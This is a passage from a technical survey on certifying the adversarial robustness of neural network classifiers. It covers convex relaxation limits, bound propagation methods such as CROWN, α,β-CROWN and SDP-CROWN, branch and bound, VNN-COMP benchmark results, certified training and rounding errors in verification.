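The theorem doesn't establish how far the barrier usually is from the truth, so Salman and colleagues measured it. They used more than 22 CPU-years to solve the optimal relaxation for ReLU networks of various sizes on MNIST and CIFAR-10, some trained normally and some for robustness. They compared the results with Wong and Kolter's closed-form dual bound, which is equivalent to Fast-Lin's. The optimal relaxation certified only slightly larger ℓ∞ radii. The distances at which projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack, found adversarial examples were still 1.5 to 5 times larger than those radii.

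They also compared upper bounds on the robust error, the share of images that an attacker can make the network misclassify at a fixed ε. In some cases they had exact answers from a mixed-integer solver, so the comparison doesn't depend entirely on the strength of an attack. The optimal relaxation again closed little of the gap. I take this as good evidence that, under ℓ∞, most of the slack comes from relaxing layer by layer rather than from poorly chosen lines, at least for networks like the ones they tested.

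The barrier applies to relaxations that know only a range for each neuron's pre-activation. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past it while still relaxing one neuron at a time, by bounding the neuron in terms of its separate inputs instead of their weighted sum. The three-input example shows why this can work. Since x₁ is at most 1 and x₃ is at least −1,

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂

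ReLU(x₂ − x₃) ≤ 1 + x₂

Adding the two gives exactly 2. Neither line is a function of the neuron's pre-activation alone, so neither is available to CROWN.

Salman and colleagues also leave out semidefinite programming, constraints that link several neurons, and hybrids with exact verifiers. These can all be tighter but take more computation. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) still starts from this trade-off, and adds joint constraints for only a few selected neurons.

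### Functions that relaxations can bound exactly

The same function can be easy or hard to bound depending on the network that computes it. This suggests a different question, which is whether some network for a given function exists on which the relaxation loses nothing. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, call an analysis precise if it returns the true output range for every box of inputs. For continuous piecewise-linear functions of one variable, they report:

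| Relaxation | Monotone functions | Convex functions | All functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | Yes | No | No |
| CROWN's lines, lower slope always 0 or always 1 | Yes | Yes | Open |
| Triangle | Yes | Yes | Open |
| Joint constraints on several neurons | Yes | Yes | Yes |

"Yes" means that every function of the given kind has some finite ReLU network that can be analysed precisely. For monotone functions, the construction sums small ramps, each made of two nested ReLUs. All the ramps reach their maximum at the same end of the interval, so adding their bounds loses no precision. Interval propagation fails on |x|, which falls and then rises.

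For convex functions, exponentially more networks can be analysed precisely with the triangle than with a fixed slope of 0, an advantage the table doesn't show. A training method that used the triangle would therefore have more such networks to find, although Baader and colleagues note that tighter relaxations make the optimisation harder.

Some functions of two or more inputs, such as max(x, y), have no finite ReLU network for which the triangle relaxation is precise on every box. For the usual form y + ReLU(x − y), with both inputs in [−1, 1], the chord gives the upper bound ½x + ½y + 1, which reaches 2, while the true maximum is 1. Other networks for max(x, y) may do better on this box, but each is too loose on some box. This is surprising because max(x, y) never decreases in either input, so two forward passes give the exact range, one with both inputs at their minimum and one with both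 at their maximum.

Large errors are still avoidable in principle. An earlier result cited by Baader and colleagues shows that, for any continuous function on a bounded region and any tolerance, there is a finite ReLU network on which even interval propagation is accurate to within that tolerance. The theorem guarantees only that such a network exists, and there is no particular reason to expect ordinary training to find it.

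### Boxing an ℓ2 ball

The ratios in the first table are much larger under ℓ2 than under ℓ∞. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen et al., 2025) explains why bound propagation is especially loose over Euclidean balls. The smallest box around an n-dimensional ball of radius ρ has sides of length 2ρ, and its corners are √n·ρ from the centre. Lines that must hold over the whole box can therefore give bounds that are looser by a factor of up to √n, which is 28 for a 784-pixel image.

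CNN-Cert does use the ball itself in concretisation, through the ℓ2 norm of the coefficients. The loss occurs earlier, when the method chooses the lines. For example, let the output be the sum of ReLU(x_i) over n inputs in a ball of radius ρ around zero. Each x_i ranges over [−ρ, ρ], so the upper lines add up to

½Σx_i + ½nρ

Over the ball, the first term is at most ½√n·ρ. With n = 100 and ρ = 1, the bound is 5 + 50 = 55, but the true maximum is only 10, reached when all inputs are equal. The slack comes from the offset of 50. Since ReLU(x) = ½x + ½|x|, an offset is valid for these slopes if it is at least ½Σ|x_i| throughout the input region. This sum is at most ½√n·ρ = 5 on the ball but reaches 50 at the corners of the box.

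If the inputs fill the box, as under ℓ∞, the same two terms give 50 + 50 = 100, which is exact. The slack therefore comes from using lines made for the whole box when the inputs fill only part of it.

The 2018 data fit this account. On the 20-node network, the attack distance is about 2.4 times the certified radius under both norms. On the two-layer convolutional network, with 3,380 hidden neurons, the ratio is 2.8 under ℓ∞ and 17 under ℓ2. But the two networks differ in many other ways, and the attack may be further from the true minimum under one norm than the other.

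Chiu and colleagues (2026) divide the slack of bound propagation into two parts. Geometric loss arises when a verifier replaces the set of possible pre-activations with a larger, simpler one, such as a box. Functional loss arises when the linear bound is looser than it could be over that simpler set. CROWN's fixed slopes can cause functional loss. On [−1, 2], for instance, its lower line is y, whose minimum is −1, while the ReLU's minimum is 0. α-CROWN has no functional loss over a box, because for any later weights some choice of slopes gives the exact minimum over that box. Its remaining slack is geometric and can be large under ℓ2.

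A tighter region may not improve the final bound if the slopes stay fixed. In the three-input example, the possible pairs (y₁, y₂) form a hexagon inside the square [−2, 2]², because y₁ + y₂ must stay between −2 and 2. Suppose a verifier uses the hexagon but keeps the slopes of ½. At the point (2, −2), which belongs to the hexagon, the output is 2 and ½y₁ + ½y₂ is 0, so the offset must stay at 2 and the final bound is still 3. If the verifier can also change the slopes to 0, it can use the constant 2 as an upper bound, which is exact on the hexagon. This constant would be unsound on the square, where the output at (2, 2) is 4. The 2025 version of SDP-CROWN is limited by fixed slopes because it takes them from α-CROWN.

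### When a product of norms certifies more

The crude certificate from the global Lipschitz constant, a product of the layers' norms, is very loose on most of Boopathy and colleagues' networks. In a few cases it beat CNN-Cert:

| Network | Norm | CNN-Cert | Norm product | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | ℓ∞ | 0.0416 | 0.0071 | 0.1145 |
| 2 layers | ℓ2 | 0.1572 | 0.2574 | 2.6119 |
| 2 layers | ℓ1 | 0.3266 | 0.9868 | 15.3137 |
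| 3 layers | ℓ2 | 0.2225 | 0.1219 | 2.6875 |
| 4 layers, batch normalisation | ℓ2 | 0.0333 | 0.3023 | 0.8678 |
| 4 layers, batch normalisation | ℓ1 | 0.0604 | 0.1053 | 6.1088 |

If the norm product was computed soundly, its larger certificate in these cases proves that the smaller one is loose, which an attack can't do. CNN-Cert's average ℓ2 radius is then too small by a factor of between 1.6 and 17 on the two-layer network, and between 9 and 26 on the batch-normalised network.

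Boxing may explain why the cruder method won. A matrix norm measures how much a layer can stretch the whole vector of values, so the corners of a box don't enter the calculation. In the example with 100 inputs, the norm product gives the exact answer of 10, against 55 for the linear bound. Boxing would also be consistent with the results for the two-layer network, where the norm product lost under ℓ∞ but won by a factor of 1.6 under ℓ2 and 3 under ℓ1, for which the box is an even worse fit. The batch-normalised network doesn't follow this pattern, since the norm product won there by a factor of about 9 under ℓ2 but only 1.7 under ℓ1.

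Depth is another source of slack. A product of norms assumes that the worst direction for one layer is also the worst for the next, which loosens the bound at every layer. With two layers the effect is small. With three, CNN-Cert already gave a larger ℓ2 radius than the norm product, and with eight layers of five filters its radius was 0.0877, compared with 0.0017 for the norm product.

The cause could also be the weights that training happened to produce. The norm product does not depend on where the neurons' ranges lie, so it would do comparatively well on a network with small norms and many unstable neurons. Batch normalisation may have produced such a network, but without the norms and the counts of unstable neurons, it is unclear which of these explanations matters most.

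Newer experiments do suggest that training plays a large part. Chiu and colleagues compared α-CROWN with a norm product under ℓ2, on networks trained to have a small Lipschitz constant and on others without such training. The figures below are from their 2026 paper. The last column is the share of images on which a PGD attack failed, and no sound verifier can certify more than that:

| Network | Small Lipschitz constant | α-CROWN | Norm product | Upper limit from attack |
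|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ConvSmall | Yes | 0% | 77.5% | 84.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ConvLarge | Yes | 2.5% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-C | Yes | 24.5% | 36.5% | 47% |
| MNIST, CNN-small | No | 3% | 0% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-small | No | 5% | 0% | 75.5% |

The norm product took roughly a second per image on ConvLarge, which has about 65,000 neurons, so a user who wants an ℓ2 certificate can compute both and keep the larger one with little extra time. This hardly helps on the last two networks, because both methods certify almost nothing there, even though the attack fails on most images.

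## How do verifiers in 2026 use and tighten these bounds?

Current verifiers use the closed-form pass as the inner step of a search. They run it many times for one image, first to tune the slopes of the lines and then on smaller and smaller cases of the same problem. The best known of these verifiers, α,β-CROWN, builds on the auto_LiRPA library. It won VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, in 2025, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that it won again in 2026.

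### Tuning the slopes

Any lower slope α between 0 and 1 is sound for an unstable ReLU, so α-CROWN (2021) can treat every lower slope as a variable and adjust them all to tighten the final bound. Ordinary deep-learning software can differentiate the bound because it is an explicit expression in the slopes.

Le and colleagues describe the procedure as a loop that starts with bounds on each neuron from interval propagation. Each round computes new bounds for every layer by backward substitution and moves each slope a small step in the direction that raises the lower bound on the output. If a step takes a slope outside [0, 1], the method resets it to the nearer endpoint. T rounds take T full backward passes. With no rounds and a fixed rule for the slopes, the procedure reduces to DeepPoly.

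The two small residual blocks from earlier show the benefit of optimising α, since CROWN's rule suits only one of them. For y = x + ReLU(x) on [−1, 1], the lower bound is −(1 + α), so gradient ascent lowers α to 0 and the bound reaches the true minimum, −1. For y = x − ReLU(x) on the same interval, the upper bound is 1 − α, so optimisation raises α to 1 and the bound reaches the true maximum, 0.

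Gradient ascent may miss the best slopes, because the bound contains products of slopes from different layers and has kinks where a coefficient changes sign. Suboptimal slopes give a looser bound, but it is still valid, so the verifier can stop after any round and keep the tightest bound so far.

Each bound on a hidden neuron has its own best slopes, just as the output bound does. α,β-CROWN tunes the slopes for these intermediate bounds together with those for the output. This may show that a neuron is stable, which a linear programming solver with fixed intermediate bounds would not.

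For other activations, the offset has to move with the slope. In the shifting method of Kern and colleagues, an upper line with slope m has the offset

b(m) = max over x in [l, u] of f(x) − m·x

For many functions, the maximum of f(x) − mx is at an end point or where the slope of f equals m. For tanh on [−1, 1] with m = 0.75, it is at x ≈ 0.55, where tanh(x) = 0.5, so the offset is about 0.088. Where no formula gives the maximum, the method encloses the function once between piecewise linear curves and uses those curves in every round. It verified up to 7.8 times as many properties as earlier methods, and needed 154 lines of code for a set of activations that takes 1,340 lines in α-CROWN.

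### Splitting a neuron into two cases

Slope tuning can't remove all the slack. In the earlier network ReLU(y₁) + ReLU(y₂), with y₁ = x₁ − x₂, y₂ = x₂ − x₃ and inputs in [−1, 1], the true maximum is 2, but the upper bound stays at 3 because it uses only the chords, which tuning doesn't change.

Branch and bound splits the problem into two cases at an unstable neuron. The ReLU outputs 0 when the neuron's input is at most 0 and passes the input on unchanged when it is at least 0, so neither case needs a relaxation for that neuron. The verifier bounds both cases, drops any it can prove safe and splits the others again.

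Suppose the property to prove is that the output stays below 2.5. The first bound, 3, is too high, so the verifier splits y₁:

- If y₁ ≤ 0, the output is at most ½y₂ + 1, which is at most 2.
- If y₁ ≥ 0, the output is at most y₁ + ½y₂ + 1 = x₁ − ½x₂ − ½x₃ + 1, which can still reach 3.

The second case needs another split, on the sign of y₂. If y₂ ≥ 0 as well, the output is x₁ − x₃, which is at most 2. If y₂ ≤ 0, the output is y₁, which is also at most 2. Together, the three cases prove the property and give the exact maximum.

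To tighten the lower bound, the verifier must also use the condition that defines a case. When y₁ ≥ 0 and y₂ ≥ 0, the output is x₁ − x₃, which is never negative because the case only contains inputs with x₁ ≥ x₂ ≥ x₃. A verifier that concretises over the whole input box instead gets a lower bound of −2, which is worse than the 0 that α-CROWN finds without splitting.

β-CROWN adds these conditions to the linear bound through multipliers. Where y ≥ 0, it subtracts βy from the lower bound for some β ≥ 0. Where y ≤ 0, it adds βy. The extra term is never positive for an input in the case, so the bound remains sound for every β ≥ 0. In the example, the lower bound becomes

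x₁ − x₃ − β₁(x₁ − x₂) − β₂(x₂ − x₃)

With β₁ = β₂ = 1, all the terms cancel and the bound is 0, the true minimum. In backward substitution, a split changes only the coefficient of the split neuron, by β. The verifier can tune the β values and the slopes together by gradient ascent. Marzari and colleagues note that this solves a problem equivalent to the linear program with the split conditions, but much faster on a GPU.

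Some combinations of splits cannot be satisfied by any network input. For example, if two neurons have inputs s and s − 0.5, the first cannot be at most 0 while the second is at least 0. With both multipliers equal to β, the extra terms in the lower bound are βs − β(s − 0.5) = 0.5β. The lower bound grows without limit as β rises, so the verifier can discard the case.

Once a case has no unstable neurons left, the network is affine there. Finding its minimum under ℓ∞ is then a linear program, and by duality the best multipliers reach that minimum exactly. With enough splits, the method is therefore exact for ReLU networks, apart from numerical error. It may need up to 2ⁿ cases for n unstable neurons, so the hardness results still apply. α,β-CROWN can also branch on smooth activations, but splitting a sigmoid's range only narrows the gap between its lines, so the same argument doesn't make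 the method exact for them.

A verifier can also split the input ranges, which works well for networks with few inputs, such as the collision-avoidance networks. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research centre CEA-List, splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks. For some small networks, α,β-CROWN instead gives its tuned limits to a mixed-integer solver.

### Cuts, clipping and joint constraints

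Each split can double the number of cases, so verifiers also try to tighten the bound within each case. One way is to add a cutting plane, a linear inequality that the real network always satisfies but the relaxation can violate. In the example, ReLU(y₁) + ReLU(y₂) ≤ 2 is such an inequality. Adding γ(2 − ReLU(y₁) − ReLU(y₂)) to the upper bound is sound for any γ ≥ 0, and γ = 1 lowers the bound from 3 to 2. The multiplier γ works like the one in β-CROWN.

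Useful cuts are hard to find. GCP-CROWN and BICCOS, two extensions of β-CROWN, use mixed-integer solvers to find them. The gain can be small. On each of five networks that Chiu and colleagues tested under ℓ2, BICCOS certified one percentage point more images than β-CROWN.

The inequality above is also a joint constraint on two neurons. Shmuel and Katz generate joint constraints only for neurons selected by the heuristics that branch and bound uses to pick its next split. Both tasks require finding the neurons whose separate relaxation loses the most precision. Their version of the Marabou verifier solved 49% more queries than the original and took 17% less time. All the networks in this test were fully connected and classified MNIST digits, so the result is only weak evidence about convolutional ones.

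*Clip-and-Verify* (2025) shrinks the input region that the verifier still has to check. Suppose the verifier has shown that the class margin is at least x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.7 for inputs in [−1, 1]². The prediction is safe wherever this expression is positive, so only inputs with x₁ + 0.5x₂ ≤ −0.7 remain. For these inputs, x₁ is at most −0.2 and x₂ is at most 0.6. The remaining box has about a third of the original area, and recomputing the bounds over it makes them tighter. The conditions from splits can shrink the region in the same way. The method also uses linear constraints to tighten the intermediate bounds directly, without an external solver. It is now part of α,β-CROWN.

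### Better lines for Euclidean balls

Under ℓ2 perturbations, much of the slack comes from computing the linear bounds over a box that encloses the ball. SDP-CROWN (Chiu et al., 2025) keeps α-CROWN's slopes but computes a tighter offset from the ball itself.

For a ball with centre x̂ and radius ρ, the task is to find an offset h such that

c·ReLU(x) ≥ g·x + h for every x in the ball,

where c holds the coefficients on the ReLUs and g the slopes of the linear bound. Chiu and colleagues derive h from semidefinite programming, a form of optimisation over matrices. One can also derive it with another multiplier. Since ρ² − ‖x − x̂‖² is never negative in the ball, subtracting λ/2 times this quantity from c·ReLU(x) − g·x can only lower the result. What remains is a separate parabola for each neuron on either side of zero, and its minimum has a formula. Adding up the minima gives

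h = −½[λ(ρ² − ‖x̂‖²) + ‖φ‖²/λ]

φᵢ = min{cᵢ − gᵢ − λx̂ᵢ, gᵢ + λx̂ᵢ, 0}

Every λ > 0 is sound, so the verifier can tune it along with α. This adds one parameter per layer.

If the ball is centred on zero, the best λ gives h = −ρ‖min{c − g, g, 0}‖₂. α-CROWN's offset is −ρ‖min{g, 0}‖₁, which is up to √n times as large in absolute value. In the earlier example with 100 ReLUs, using h instead of α-CROWN's offset lowers the upper bound from 55 to 10, the exact maximum.

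Training had kept ConvLarge's Lipschitz constant small. On this network, SDP-CROWN certified 63.5% of images, the product of norms certified 47.5%, and the best method with branch and bound certified 6%. On a small fully connected MNIST network, however, SDP-CROWN certified 32.5%, while GCP-CROWN certified 41%.

SDP-CROWN works less well on networks without such training because it bounds deeper layers loosely. A weight matrix turns a ball into an ellipsoid, usually a tilted one, and SDP-CROWN encloses this in an ellipsoid aligned with the axes. For example, if two neurons both compute x₁ + x₂ over the unit disc, their values are always equal, so the true set is a line segment. SDP-CROWN encloses this segment in a disc of radius 2, which allows the two values to differ by up to 2.8.

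Affine-image SDP-CROWN, the 2026 successor by Chiu and colleagues, keeps the exact image of the earlier ellipsoid under the weights as an additional constraint and tunes the slopes g freely. Backward substitution stays the same. After each layer, the method passes the coefficients Wᵀg to the layer before and adds the new offset to the total.

The extra constraint requires a number at least as large as the largest eigenvalue of a matrix M built from the layer's weights. Imposing this exactly would mean solving a large semidefinite program at every step. The method uses a bound from the rows of M instead, the largest value over i of

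Mᵢᵢ + Σ (lⱼ/lᵢ)|Mᵢⱼ|, summed over j ≠ i

and this is sound for any positive scaling l. Take the matrix with rows (4, 1) and (1, 1), whose largest eigenvalue is about 4.30. Without scaling, the bound is 5. With l₂/l₁ = 0.3, it is 4.33. Gradient ascent tunes l together with the slopes.

The table gives the share of images certified under ℓ2 on five networks without Lipschitz training. The last column is the share that survived an attack:

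| Network and radius | β-CROWN | BICCOS | SDP-CROWN | Affine-image | Affine-image, branch and bound | Limit from attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST CNN-small, ordinary training, 0.15 | 29.5% | 30.5% | 42% | 69% | 86.5% | 98% |
| MNIST CNN-small, adversarial training, 0.25 | 2.5% | 3.5% | 33% | 90.5% | 96.5% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-small, 8/255 | 24% | 25% | 34.5% | 51.5% | 61.5% | 75.5% |
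| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv, 32/255 | 12.5% | 13.5% | 9% | 39.5% | 49% | 63.5% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv4, 32/255 | 12.5% | 13.5% | 14.5% | 37.5% | 42% | 53% |

Chiu and colleagues report a 17% to 57.5% improvement over the best earlier method, or 27% to 63.5% with branch and bound. The table shows that these are percentage points. On the second network, for example, 57.5 is the difference between 90.5 and 33.

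With branch and bound, the new method averaged 7 to 49 seconds per image, while β-CROWN and BICCOS averaged more than 100 of the 150 seconds allowed. On these five networks, Chiu and colleagues added the affine-image constraint only at the first layer, so the gains don't show how well it works deeper in a network. The CIFAR-10 results are also still 11 to 14.5 points below the attack limit.

### The scale of current benchmarks

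VNN-COMP results are more independent because the organisers run all the tools on hardware of equal cost. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) list eight teams and 25 benchmarks in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The 2026 edition had 13 tools, 30 benchmarks and 3,618 cases, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct answer scored 10 points, a wrong one lost 150, and a timeout or an "unknown" scored nothing.

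Many of the benchmarks have the layers that CNN-Cert covered in 2018:

| Benchmark | Layers | Parameters | Inputs | Cases | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Residual, batch normalisation | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 100 s |
| Tiny ImageNet | Residual, batch normalisation | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 100 s |
| Vision transformers | Residual, batch normalisation | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 100 s |
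| Traffic signs | Max-pooling, batch normalisation | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 45 | 480 s |
| VGG-16 | Max-pooling | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 20 min on average |
| Collins Aerospace | Residual, max-pooling | 1.8 million | 1.2 million | 6 | 1 h on average |

The competition's CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet networks have eight residual blocks and 17 to 19 convolutions. Verifiers have 100 seconds to decide whether one fixed radius is safe. That is an easier problem than finding a radius, which took CNN-Cert about an hour and a half for one image on a much shallower, seven-layer Tiny ImageNet network.

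Parameter counts alone can be misleading, because difficulty also depends on the input region. Some VGG-16 cases change a single pixel, while others change all 150,528 input values. The vision transformers are much smaller, but they contain softmax functions and products of computed values. Their ℓ∞ radius is only 1/255. The traffic-sign networks round activations to ±1, and their radii range from 1 to 15.

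The cases aren't a random sample of images either, because for CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and the vision transformers, the benchmark organisers removed images that plain CROWN could already certify. A tool's success rate on these benchmarks therefore measures what the newer techniques add and understates how many ordinary images it can handle.

SuperSimple, a 2026 entry that uses only simple techniques, came ninth of 13. It runs an attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and gives up if none of them settles the case. Vibecheck, which combines tuned slopes with several other enclosures and a GPU branch-and-bound search, came second. PyRAT, which uses zonotopes (sets that track how values depend on shared variables), came third.

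The ReluSplitter benchmark tests how much a network's form affects verification. It rewrites a network to compute the same function with more unstable neurons. For instance, one can replace an always-active neuron's value y with ReLU(y − t) − ReLU(t − y) + t, which equals y. With t in the middle of y's range, both new ReLUs are unstable and need a relaxation.

### Training networks that are easier to certify

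Certified training rewards narrow ranges, so fewer neurons are unstable and branch and bound needs fewer splits. Rewarding narrow ranges also restricts the weights, which makes the network less accurate on unchanged images.

Kaulen trained six such networks for VNN-COMP 2026 and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Ladner and colleagues list the results, with ℓ∞ radii:

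| Data and radius | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Seven-layer | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide seven-layer | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Seven-layer | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide seven-layer | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Seven-layer | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
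| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Wide seven-layer | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

The loss of accuracy depends strongly on the radius. On CIFAR-10, raising the radius from 2/255 to 8/255 lowered the ordinary seven-layer network's accuracy on unchanged images by 26 percentage points. Even at 2/255, its accuracy is well below that of classifiers trained only for accuracy, which exceed 90%, though usually with larger networks.

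About 5% of the cases (2,994 of 60,000) timed out, which is enough to affect comparisons between networks. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but it would reach 74.61% if all its unresolved images were safe, while the narrower network could reach at most 72.62%. So it isn't clear which is more robust. The much lower timeout rate at 8/255 may mean that training for a larger radius removes more unstable neurons.

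Another approach is to penalise the product of the layers' norms during training. Le and colleagues did this for a network that reconstructs images from radio signals. For their large model, the product fell from 215.6 to 25.5, and the certified limit on the average pixel error fell from above 1 to 0.08. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so a limit above 1 is useless. In a separate test with real radio hardware, the worst error they observed was 0.082, against a certified limit of 0.128.

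### What does rounding do to a certificate?

All the derivations assume exact arithmetic, but computers round nearly every result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because 100,000,000 + 1 is rounded to 100,000,000, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. The result of a long sum therefore depends on the order of the terms, which can differ between a CPU and a GPU.

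Rounding affects a certificate in two places. Rounding inside the verifier can push a computed lower bound slightly above the true one, so a margin that appears to be just above zero may be negative. The deployed network also rounds its own results, so it isn't exactly the function in the proof. A certificate with a comfortable margin will usually hold despite both errors, but one with a margin of a millionth may not.

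A verifier can account for rounding errors by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, or by adding a proven allowance for the error. Of the 13 tools in VNN-COMP 2026, only PyRAT is described as floating-point sound, and only when run on a CPU. α,β-CROWN computes in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic, and using 64-bit makes the errors much smaller but doesn't bound them.

Earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that violated the property's conditions by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it, and both could count as correct. In 2026, the organisers recomputed each counterexample with fixed software on a CPU. The input had to satisfy the conditions exactly. If the output satisfied them only to within 10⁻⁴, the tool received its points, but the organisers didn't use the counterexample to penalise a tool that had claimed a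 proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the recomputed output is also rounded, so counterexamples very close to the boundary remain ambiguous.

Programming errors are another risk, and two benchmarks can reveal them. SoundnessBench includes hidden counterexamples that attacks rarely find, so a verifier that reports a proof for one of those cases has a fault. SAT ReLU encodes 100 logic puzzles with known answers as networks, using much the same construction as Katz and colleagues' NP-completeness proof.

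Some positive answers are not meant as proofs. SobolBox, another 2026 entrant, reports a property as safe when its sampled outputs stay within the limits, an approach its developer calls unsound. Marzari and colleagues estimate the intermediate bounds from random samples and then apply backward substitution as usual. Their radii were up to 3.62 times as large as those from worst-case methods, but hold only with a stated confidence of at least 99%.
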